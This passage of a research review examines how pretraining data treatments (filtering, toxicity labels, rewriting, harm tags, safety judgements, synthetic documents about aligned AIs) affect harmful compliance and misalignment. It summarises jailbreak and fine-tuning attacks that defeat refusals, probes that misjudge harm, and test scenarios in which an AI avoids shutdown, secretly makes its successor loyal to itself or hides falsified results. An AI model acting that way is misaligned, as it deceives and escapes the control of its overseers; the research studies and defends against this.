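Most of these studies infer from the models' behaviour that knowledge is missing. Chen, Tucker and colleagues report only test scores and how well the models predict text. Glarou and Jaggi do the same, and leave the study of internal representations to future work. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by altering their activations, but judged the result by the models' answers.

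Rathi and Radford examined their models' internals with the linear probes described in the previous section. The probes did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease, which is the most direct evidence here that filtering keeps the details of a subject out of a model, though a decoder like the one Reisizadeh and colleagues used might recover more.

Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly different texts would update different weights. Even unlabeled Spanish text mainly affected the reserved weights, as their explanation predicts. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights, so update size does not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

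A more decisive experiment is now possible because EleutherAI has released 18 models from its project, including the unfiltered one. Its *deep ignorance unfiltered* page lists 101 saved pretraining checkpoints. Researchers could train the same kind of decoder on an unfiltered model, one with circuit breaking and a filtered one. If filtering prevents knowledge from forming, the decoder should recover answers from the first two models but not from the filtered one.

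### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering seems to work less well against dispositions, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered to remove harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data, and a series of examples in the prompt could still make them misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

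O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against compliance with harmful requests because the knowledge depends on more precise information. A laboratory procedure consists of specific facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has never seen those facts is unlikely to guess them. Compliance doesn't require such facts, since a model can learn to follow instructions from recipes and homework answers, then follow a harmful instruction in the same way. Filtering out every document that teaches this would also remove the model's ability to be helpful. The same reasoning applies to toxicity. Rathi and Radford expect that filtering could also reduce misbehaviour learned from texts about AI, but they did not test this.

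Data that looks harmless can still misalign a model, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found.

A filter judges each document separately, so it can miss dangerous knowledge that a model might infer from many documents together. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered information, and lists as an open question whether models could gain dangerous capabilities this way from text that passes a filter. It also cites a case in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Developers often do not publish how much they filtered, which makes it hard to tell in such cases whether the filter missed dangerous text or the model inferred the knowledge from what remained.

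## What changes inside a model when harmful text is rewritten, labelled or introduced later?

Filtering harmful documents out of pretraining data works less well against dispositions than against knowledge, and it removes text from which a model could learn to recognise harm. Some researchers therefore keep the subject matter of these documents but rewrite or label the text, or change when in pretraining the model reads it.

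### Labelling sentences as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the approach that later labelling methods build on. They put a "good" marker before each sentence to which an automatic classifier gave a low toxicity score and a "bad" marker before every other sentence, then pretrained models on the marked text. They started generation with the "good" marker so that the model would produce the kind of text that had followed it in training.

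A made-up example shows what this can achieve. Suppose 4 of every 100 sentences are toxic, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of the toxic sentences and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 95.4 sentences then get the "good" marker, and 0.4 of those are toxic:

0.4 ÷ 95.4 ≈ 0.4 per cent

A model that imitates the "good" text would produce toxic sentences about a tenth as often as one trained on unmarked text. Deleting the flagged sentences would leave the same share of toxic sentences, 0.4 per cent, but the model would learn nothing from the deleted text.

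Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Labelling reduced the average toxicity of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filtering also did well, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks (avoiding personal information and following a style guide for code).

Labels worked best when used from the start. On the personal-information task, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when labels began halfway through, and 0.0023 when they covered only about the last tenth. Labelling did not make the models secure, since automated attacks were still getting more effective after ten rounds. The study compared only outputs and benchmark scores, so it does not show whether labels change how a model represents toxicity or only connect toxic output to a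 marker.

### Rewriting, refusals and tags

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) combines several treatments in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers score each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the higher score is used so that few harmful documents are missed. Documents that score 0 are left unchanged. A language model rewrites those that score 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the risks. It turns documents that score 4 or 5 into conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why, then turns these conversations into articles about the ethics of the subject.

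The scores depend heavily on the classifier. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models the team tried, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because a joke in the article described the sun as a ball sending out radiation. The team chose a different model for scoring.

The fourth treatment is a harm tag, a special token that the researchers insert at random at 5 per cent of the positions in harmful text and never in safe text. For a made-up passage, rewriting and tagging might look like this:

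| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Drain still blocked? Pour in bleach and whatever other cleaner you have. |
| Rewritten | Some people pour bleach and other cleaners into a blocked drain. This is dangerous, because the mixture can give off poisonous gas. |
| Tagged | Drain still blocked? Pour in bleach [harm tag] and whatever other cleaner you have. |

Rewriting can change a document much more than this. In one case, it turned a picture-archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching and racism to a child. The opening of the new version omits the place and the date, although the method is meant to preserve facts.

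Other projects have made rewriting more general. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) shows that a language model can detoxify text without special training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) pretrains a new model with the help of a finished one, which rewrites passages and judges the new model's continuations for quality, safety and factual accuracy.

### Attack success before and after fine-tuning

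Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Directly after pretraining, the rate was 44 per cent for a standard model and 11 per cent for the safety-pretrained one. All the models then received the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals. Maini and colleagues describe the rates after this training as near zero, but they also write that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled in the next step, which implies that it started that step at about 10 per cent.

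In that step, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. These have nothing to do with safety, but such training often weakens refusals.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents that score 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% |
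| The above plus harm tags | About 8% |
| Unfiltered, with harm tags only in post-training | About 30% |

Training on only the safest documents gave a worse result than no filtering, which fits the finding that some toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress. Maini and colleagues attribute the largest gain to moral education, but refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by only 5.1. Each treatment was added to the previous ones, so the comparison cannot show what the later ones would do alone. Average scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, from 42.8 per cent with unfiltered data to 42.9 per cent with rewriting, refusals and moral education.

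Maini and colleagues report an overall improvement from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. The last part of that improvement probably depends on a special way of generating text as well as on the data.

### Using the tag to choose words

The special method, SafeBeam, adapts beam search, which develops several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

1. It extends every continuation with several possible next tokens.
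2. For each result, it looks up the probability that the model would produce the harm tag next.
3. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the most probable continuations.

Suppose the text so far is "The quickest way to stop the dog next door barking is to", and the search keeps two continuations.

| Next word | Probability | Probability that the tag comes next |
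|---|---|---|
| hurt | 0.35 | 0.040 |
| ask | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| call | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| scare | 0.15 | 0.015 |

Ordinary beam search keeps "hurt" and "ask". SafeBeam discards "hurt" and "scare", then keeps "ask" and "call". It always discards half of the continuations, so if all of them are harmful, some harmful ones remain.

All the tag probabilities are low because the tag is rare even in harmful text. If a model predicts the tag as well as possible, then

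probability of the tag ≈ 0.05 × probability that the text is harmful

so 0.040 means the model treats the text as 80 per cent likely to be harmful. Tagging therefore trains the model to detect harm at every position.

Learning to predict the tag should also change the model's internals. Because a model's last step is linear, it can predict the tag well only if harmful and safe text differ along some direction in the last layer, which is what a linear probe is trained to find. Maini and colleagues intended the tag to separate the two kinds of text internally, but they tested only the model's behaviour.

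### When to introduce the treatments

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the interventions began and probed the models' activations. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and introducing the rewritten documents, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining* after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. They trained a fourth model on only safe text throughout. They repeated the comparison without the tags.

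The best starting point depended on how the models generated text. In ordinary decoding, a model picks each token at random from the ten most probable, weighted by their probabilities.

| Model tested | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 0% or 20% | 0% |
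| Under attack by GCG, which searches for text that defeats refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the safe-only model was the least safe base model. It also did worse on trivia, answering 6.0 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model that had the treatments from the start.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language first, because very early safety data might teach it shallow rules. But they also suggest that an early start gives the association between tag and harm more time to strengthen. They did not test either explanation. Models that started earlier also saw more treated text. Sam and colleagues note that more treated text did not consistently make models safer, but quantity could still matter if a moderate amount is best. A stronger test would place the same amount of treated text at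 different points in training. The results also appear to rest on one pretrained model per condition, so chance differences between runs could explain some of them.

### Clean separation without the safest behaviour

Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on the first, 13th and last layers of the base and post-trained models to distinguish web passages that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe. An earlier start made safe and harmful text easier to separate. The effect was slight without tags and much clearer with them. The trend was similar at all three layers, with the greatest separation at the last.

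The tag probably accounts for much of this, because predicting it requires a harm direction in the last layer. The probe's labels also came from the scoring scheme used to assign the tags, so the probe partly tests whether the models learned that scheme. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that in other models, probes on middle layers detected harmful content better than probes on the last layer.

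The earliest start produced the cleanest separation, but a later start often produced the safest behaviour under ordinary decoding. A developer who used probe accuracy to choose between these models could pick the wrong one. The decoding method explains part of the discrepancy. SafeBeam uses the tag at every step, so a clear harm direction helps it, whereas in ordinary decoding the direction may not affect the answer. But this explanation is incomplete, because the later starts resisted GCG better even with SafeBeam.

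Earlier research had shown that a model can register harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified two directions in post-trained models, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

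Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. The harmfulness signal also remained after fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful instructions, so a harm probe would still score well on a model that had become dangerous. *HARC* (2026) likewise reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers in five model families.

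Harmful and harmless content are also often well separated inside models without special safety pretraining. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small classifiers on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B detected harmful content with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 83 to 99 per cent on three benchmarks.

Probes may not be detecting harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that classified over 98 per cent of test requests correctly when these came from the same datasets as the training requests. On harmful requests from other datasets, accuracy fell below 50 per cent, and some probes classified almost all of them as harmless. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on test requests from the training datasets.

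They then replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful, so their accuracy was only between 8 and 37 per cent. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

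Sam and colleagues applied their probes to web passages rather than requests, but the probes could rely on similar cues, such as a document's subject or style. To use probes as evidence that a model is safe, researchers would also need to show that its refusals depend on the harm direction, for example by erasing that direction and checking whether the refusals disappear. Nobody appears to have done this for models with different starting times.

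### Writing safety judgements into the text

The harm tag can appear before the harmful part of a passage, so it does not teach a model to judge what it has just written. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Safety Reflection Pretraining, which splits each document into segments of about 100 words and inserts a small classifier's verdict directly after each one. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence. The document ends after an unsafe verdict, which teaches the model to stop there. Post-training uses the same format, and the finished model judges its own answer as it writes, using ordinary decoding.

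They also offer evidence that safe data can produce unsafe behaviour. They trained models with 135 million parameters on data about invented drugs and their effects. The data could include statements that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure counted as harmful. The first attack in the table supplies the beginning of the model's answer, and the second fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

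| Treatment of the pretraining data | Attack success, answer started | Attack success, after fine-tuning | Accuracy on permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove statements that go from a harmful effect to a drug | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Rewrite those statements with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| Remove all mention of harmful effects | Near zero | Near zero | 53.9% |
| Remove as in the first row, and add safety judgements | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

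The models were trained on text stating which drugs cause harmful effects, and they learned from harmless examples how to go from an effect to a drug that causes it. By combining the two, they could go from a harmful effect to a drug, even though the filter had removed every statement that did this. This is a controlled example of a model inferring dangerous knowledge from text that passes a filter, though in a very simple world.

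For their experiments on natural text, Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In their most informative experiment, they compared models given the judgements in pretraining, post-training, both or neither. The table shows how often these models complied with harmful requests.

| Where the judgements appear | GCG, first set of requests | GCG, second set of requests | Answer started by the attacker |
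|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Judgements in pretraining alone did not help, and on the second set of requests they coincided with a much higher compliance rate. But adding them to the same kind of post-training reduced the remaining compliance by 41 to 79 per cent. It also raised the share of unsafe answers the model recognised from 80 to 91 per cent, with slightly more false alarms. Using both stages always gave the lowest attack success rate in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, although larger models became better at classifying safety with post-training alone.

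The spacing between judgements also affected compliance. When the attacker wrote the start of the answer, the compliance rate of models with 360 million parameters was 21 per cent if judgements appeared every 100 words, 27 per cent if every 200, and 39 per cent if every 300. It was 33 per cent if every 1,000, so the benefit did not decline steadily as judgements got further apart.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested SafeLM with ordinary decoding. When the attacker wrote the start of the answer, SafeLM complied with 60.9 per cent of requests, slightly less than the 64.2 per cent for their standard model. It refused some harmless requests too, including one for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare. The two models differ in their pretraining and post-training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rewriting and tags, but it suggests that the gains in *Safety Pretraining*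 do not extend to every attack.

The safety judgements have a similar weakness. They persisted after fine-tuning when the company running the model mixed in about 30 of its own examples and prompted the model to begin each answer with a judgement. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 20.8 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics, and from 7 to 79.5 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can leave out both measures.

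Li, Tang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. Pretraining on judgements might sharpen the representation of harm, strengthen its connection to stopping, or make the judgement format harder to forget. Zhao, Huang and colleagues' steering test could help distinguish the first two if researchers used it to compare models trained on judgements in both pretraining and post-training with models trained on them only in post-training.

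## Do texts about AI systems shape how a model acts as an AI?

Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI, after the model has already been trained on a great deal of text about AIs. A web corpus contains plot summaries of films in which computers turn on their makers, news about chatbots that misbehaved, and research papers on how a future system might deceive its developers. A model that learns from this text how AIs behave may behave the same way when asked to act as one. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher posting as TurnTrout, drew attention to this possibility, called self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). Grosse and colleagues had already found a hint of it. A scene with a pleading spaceship computer was the strongest influence on a model's refusal to be shut down. But Transformer's *Why AI reading science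 fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the problem still "pretty hypothetical".

### From characters in the corpus to an assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one way that texts about AI systems could shape how a model acts as an AI. To predict stories, speeches and forum posts, a model has to learn how many different characters, or personas, think and behave. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and the model writes this character's lines in every conversation. Because the Assistant is an AI, it draws on the AI characters in the pretraining data as well as the human ones.

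Some evidence that texts about AI systems shape a model's behavior comes from models that act on descriptions of themselves. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

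A base model's alignment prior is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws on when asked to act as an AI assistant. On this account, it depends on which characters the model considers likely:

probability of a misaligned choice = sum over characters of (probability of the character × probability that this character makes the choice)

Suppose a model has learned to imitate two kinds of AI, a rogue kind that makes the misaligned choice 80 per cent of the time and a helpful kind that makes it 10 per cent of the time. If the model gives each kind a probability of 0.5, it makes the misaligned choice 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45 per cent of the time. If extra documents about helpful AIs lower the rogue kind's probability to 0.1, the rate falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17 per cent.

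The same reasoning suggests why post-training might not erase the prior. Each training answer works as evidence about the character:

new odds of rogue to helpful = old odds × (probability of the answer from the rogue ÷ probability of the answer from the helpful AI)

The rogue and the helpful AI would give the same recipe for soup, so even a thousand recipes would not change the odds between them. An answer that accepts being shut down is more informative. If the rogue would give it 20 per cent of the time and the helpful AI 90 per cent, even odds become 0.22 to 1, and the rogue's probability falls from 50 to 18 per cent. But if the rogue hides its intentions, it would give that answer too, and the odds would hardly change. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't fully support treating fine-tuning purely as this kind of update.

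They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. On one view, the model only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. On the opposite view, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant only while this serves them. On an intermediate view, post-training creates a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no single character has that aim.

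One experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. Researchers wrote the start of a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then let the model finish the message. It continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base model showed no such preference in most versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the user's text, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

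If the character a model plays explains nearly all of its behavior, better role models in the corpus should produce a better assistant. But networks that start from random values can learn through reinforcement learning alone to pursue goals in games such as chess and Go, with no text to imitate. Heavy reinforcement learning might likewise give a language model goals that come from no character in its corpus, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs might not prevent that.

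### Four models with different reading about AI

The first controlled test of the hypothesis is *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four main versions:

- **Unfiltered:** the ordinary corpus.
- **Filtered:** the corpus without most text about AI.
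- **Misaligned AIs added:** the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave badly.
- **Aligned AIs added:** the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents in which AIs behave well.

The keyword filter removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as Skynet, or a general term such as "large language models", as well as any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The researchers tuned the list of terms until it caught all 230 of their labelled examples of text about misaligned AI or similar conflicts while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. The filter removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, including articles on biology and military affairs that had little to do with AI. The researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of others.

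Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions used to measure misalignment, basing them on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, is always one that would help with many different aims.

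For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents took the form of news reports, research papers, stories and lectures, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. They made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens. The other 1,503 questions, based on the textbook, had no matching documents and served as a held-out test.

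The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Two more models were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining. The prompts for the base models included a statement that they were an AI, while those for the post-trained models contained only the question and instructions for answering it.

| Pretraining data | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
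|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |

Adding text about aligned AIs had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. The added text still made a difference after post-training, which was the same for all the models and included about 150,000 safety examples. When the prompt also asked the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on matched questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the added text.

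Combining the two treatments helped only slightly more than just adding documents about aligned AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that a filtered model has been trained on very little text about AIs in dangerous situations, and so has little basis for judging its options in one. The added documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A similar argument supports keeping some toxic text in a corpus, since training on examples of bad behaviour may help a model avoid it.

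The improvement came with some loss of ability. The unfiltered model averaged 49 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained on texts about aligned AIs throughout and 47 per cent for the one given them only in midtraining. Some scores fell further, such as on a set of easy science questions, where the model given these texts throughout scored 74 per cent and the unfiltered one 85. The researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they could not tell how much of these differences was due to chance.

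### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that text about AI can improve behaviour is stronger than the evidence that ordinary text about AI makes it worse. The unfiltered base model gave the misaligned answer 45 per cent of the time, but guessing would produce it 50 per cent of the time, so the result may reflect guessing as much as anything the model learned about how AIs behave. This model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. Adding text about misaligned AIs throughout training raised the rate only to 51 per cent, and after post-training the model trained on that text did better than the unfiltered one.

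Adding text about misaligned AIs during midtraining had a clearer effect, raising the rate to 67 per cent in the base model. After post-training, the rate was still 10 points higher than in the unfiltered model. Text of this kind can therefore make a model worse, at least when it is concentrated late in training. Tice and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that early exposure may instead make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues proposed for toxicity.

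A second doubt is that the aligned documents may match the test too closely. A model trained on thousands of accounts of an AI refusing to corrupt its successor may have learned the right answer to a question about that without becoming more trustworthy in general. The effect was nearly as large on the held-out questions, which partly eases this concern. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same subjects, such as deception and seeking power.

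Results with fiction strengthen the doubt. Stories such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion reduced misaligned choices far less than the targeted documents did. The researchers acknowledge that the targeted documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. A model may also learn less from a novel about how an AI should act, because most of the text is plot and scenery.

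The multiple-choice format is a further weakness. Choosing the letter beside "accept being shut down" is much easier than accepting shutdown during a long task with access to tools, and models of this size are not capable enough for that more realistic test. The format also makes it hard to tell whether a model has a different disposition or is just better at recognising the answer a developer would want.

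The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which had its own post-training and no specially added documents about aligned AIs, chose the misaligned action 15 per cent of the time on the matched questions. This is close to the 13 per cent for the model trained with such documents throughout. Olmo 3 was trained on over ten times as much text and differs in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. It still shows that a model can score well on this test without the added documents.

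It is also unclear whether the documents have to appear early in training. The researchers tested this by training the finished unfiltered base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about aligned AIs. The misalignment rate was 1 per cent before post-training and 15 per cent after it, nearly as low as with aligned documents throughout, which took about ten times as much synthetic text. Most of the benefit on these questions can therefore be achieved without changing all of pretraining. A model given the synthetic documents only during midtraining did worse after post-training (24 per cent) with the same amount of synthetic text, and nobody has explained why.

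All these results concern the models' choices, so they leave open whether the documents changed how the models represent an AI assistant or only linked certain kinds of question to certain answers.

### When character traits become directions

Other researchers have looked for characters in models' activations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to find when directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor form.

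A base model does not reliably follow instructions such as "be evil", so the researchers described a character and had the model continue the text. One description introduced Alex, a man who intends to cause harm, and the model had to say what he would do if he found his neighbour's wallet. A matching description made Alex harmless. The researchers kept only coherent continuations that showed the intended trait, and steered the model with the difference between the average activations for the two descriptions.

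Directions that worked for steering existed after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or roughly 12 billion tokens. They may form earlier, since the method only works on models that can already write coherent text. The evil direction reached its full effect almost at once, while the humorous one still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

The early directions continued to change. Their cosine similarity with the final ones started at about 0.3, well above the 0.016 or so that is typical of two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The early directions also still worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them with new ones. Of the post-training stages, direct preference optimisation weakened their effect the most.

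The results were broadly similar for Apertus, whose first available checkpoint comes after 1.4 per cent of pretraining. One exception that matters for safety is that evil directions from most of Apertus's pretraining hardly affected the finished assistant, so the persistence seen in Olmo 3 may not be general.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining, especially its earliest part, is the natural place to influence these traits. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because the researchers tracked models through training without changing the corpus. The results therefore don't show which documents formed the directions or whether different documents would have formed different ones. A direction that exists early may also be easy to change later.

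### The direction of the Assistant

Individual traits do not show where the Assistant comes from. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three post-trained models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the average activation for each. In all three, the main difference among the roles ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, and the model's normal behaviour as an assistant lay almost at the professional end. They define the Assistant Axis as

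*v* = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the other roles

Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, one model normally named the company that developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that asked them to play a villain.

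The researchers then steered two base models with the axis taken from their post-trained versions. When asked to continue "My job is to", the steered models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. So the direction already had a meaning before post-training, mainly to do with helpful people. Lu and colleagues think post-training adds the association with being an AI.

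This complicates the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment. If the Assistant develops largely from human professionals, text about doctors and teachers may shape it as much as text about robots does. Human professionals could also guide how the model gives ordinary advice, while AI characters could influence how it answers questions about shutdown or its own goals. Neither study of directions tested this.

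When researchers had a model play a role and then made a harmful request, the model complied more often the further the role had moved it from the Assistant along the axis, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone is a poor guide to compliance, since models complied more often as a demon than as an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant. Models also drifted away from the Assistant without any attack, especially in conversations with distressed users or about the nature of AI.

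To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum *τ* for how far an activation *h* must point along the axis:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5, an activation that reaches only 3 along the axis gets 2 added in that direction, while one that reaches 6 stays the same. Applying this method to several layers cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering benchmark scores. The direction therefore influences behaviour as well as reflecting it. But the method works on a finished model, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether different pretraining data would make the Assistant more stable.

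### Writing the Assistant into the corpus

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to create the Assistant during pretraining instead of leaving post-training to assemble it from other characters. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the model, and had a language model add short comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment responds in the first person to the text before it and explains how the constitution applies. A special marker precedes each comment, and the same marker later opens the assistant's turn in conversations. For example, after a passage that recommends cheating elderly customers, the comment might object to the deception and cite the relevant article.

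Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was not, so that the character would not appear only alongside harmful text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added about 0.55 per cent to the training data. In post-training, the models learned from 300,000 conversations in which the assistant spoke in the same voice and referred to the same values.

Unlike the studies of existing models, this one varied the training data. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with the comments throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, in both, or not at all. They also trained a model that learned nothing from the harmful documents. The version with comments throughout pretraining and the version with them only in midtraining learned from exactly the same tokens. This makes the comparison a better test of timing than the one in *Alignment Pretraining*, where starting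 early also meant training on more synthetic text.

One test used moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug relied on invented results, and must either report this or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option, such as deception, 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model with comments only in midtraining, which did no better than the ordinary model. Comments from the start also shifted the models' top values from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice.

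All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than those trained without them, and comments in midtraining alone were enough. The dilemma results followed a different pattern, which suggests that refusing harmful requests and choosing well in a dilemma depend partly on different things.

The advantage of an early start was much smaller in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. On the dilemmas, these models gained about 4 points over midtraining alone. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap. They also measured choices from the probabilities of fixed answers, because models of this size often hedge when they write freely, so the doubts about multiple-choice tests apply here too.

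The finding on timing seems to conflict with that of Tice and colleagues, whose documents worked well when added late. The results may differ because the tests did. Their documents described AIs in situations like those in the questions, so a model could quickly learn from them how an AI should respond. The dilemmas require a model to apply general values to unfamiliar cases, which might take longer to learn. Nobody has given both tests to models trained on each kind of data.

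### Does the character carry over?

Most of the benefit in the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used the original answers from ordinary datasets instead of answers with the same voice and values as the comments. Minder and colleagues call this link between the two stages persona binding. Putting a well-behaved character in the corpus is therefore not enough, because post-training may select a different one.

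To test whether anything learned only in pretraining reached the assistant, researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with comments throughout still cited the missing articles at 21 per cent of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them. This shows that the character's knowledge partly carries over to the assistant, but not that the assistant acts on the values it cites.

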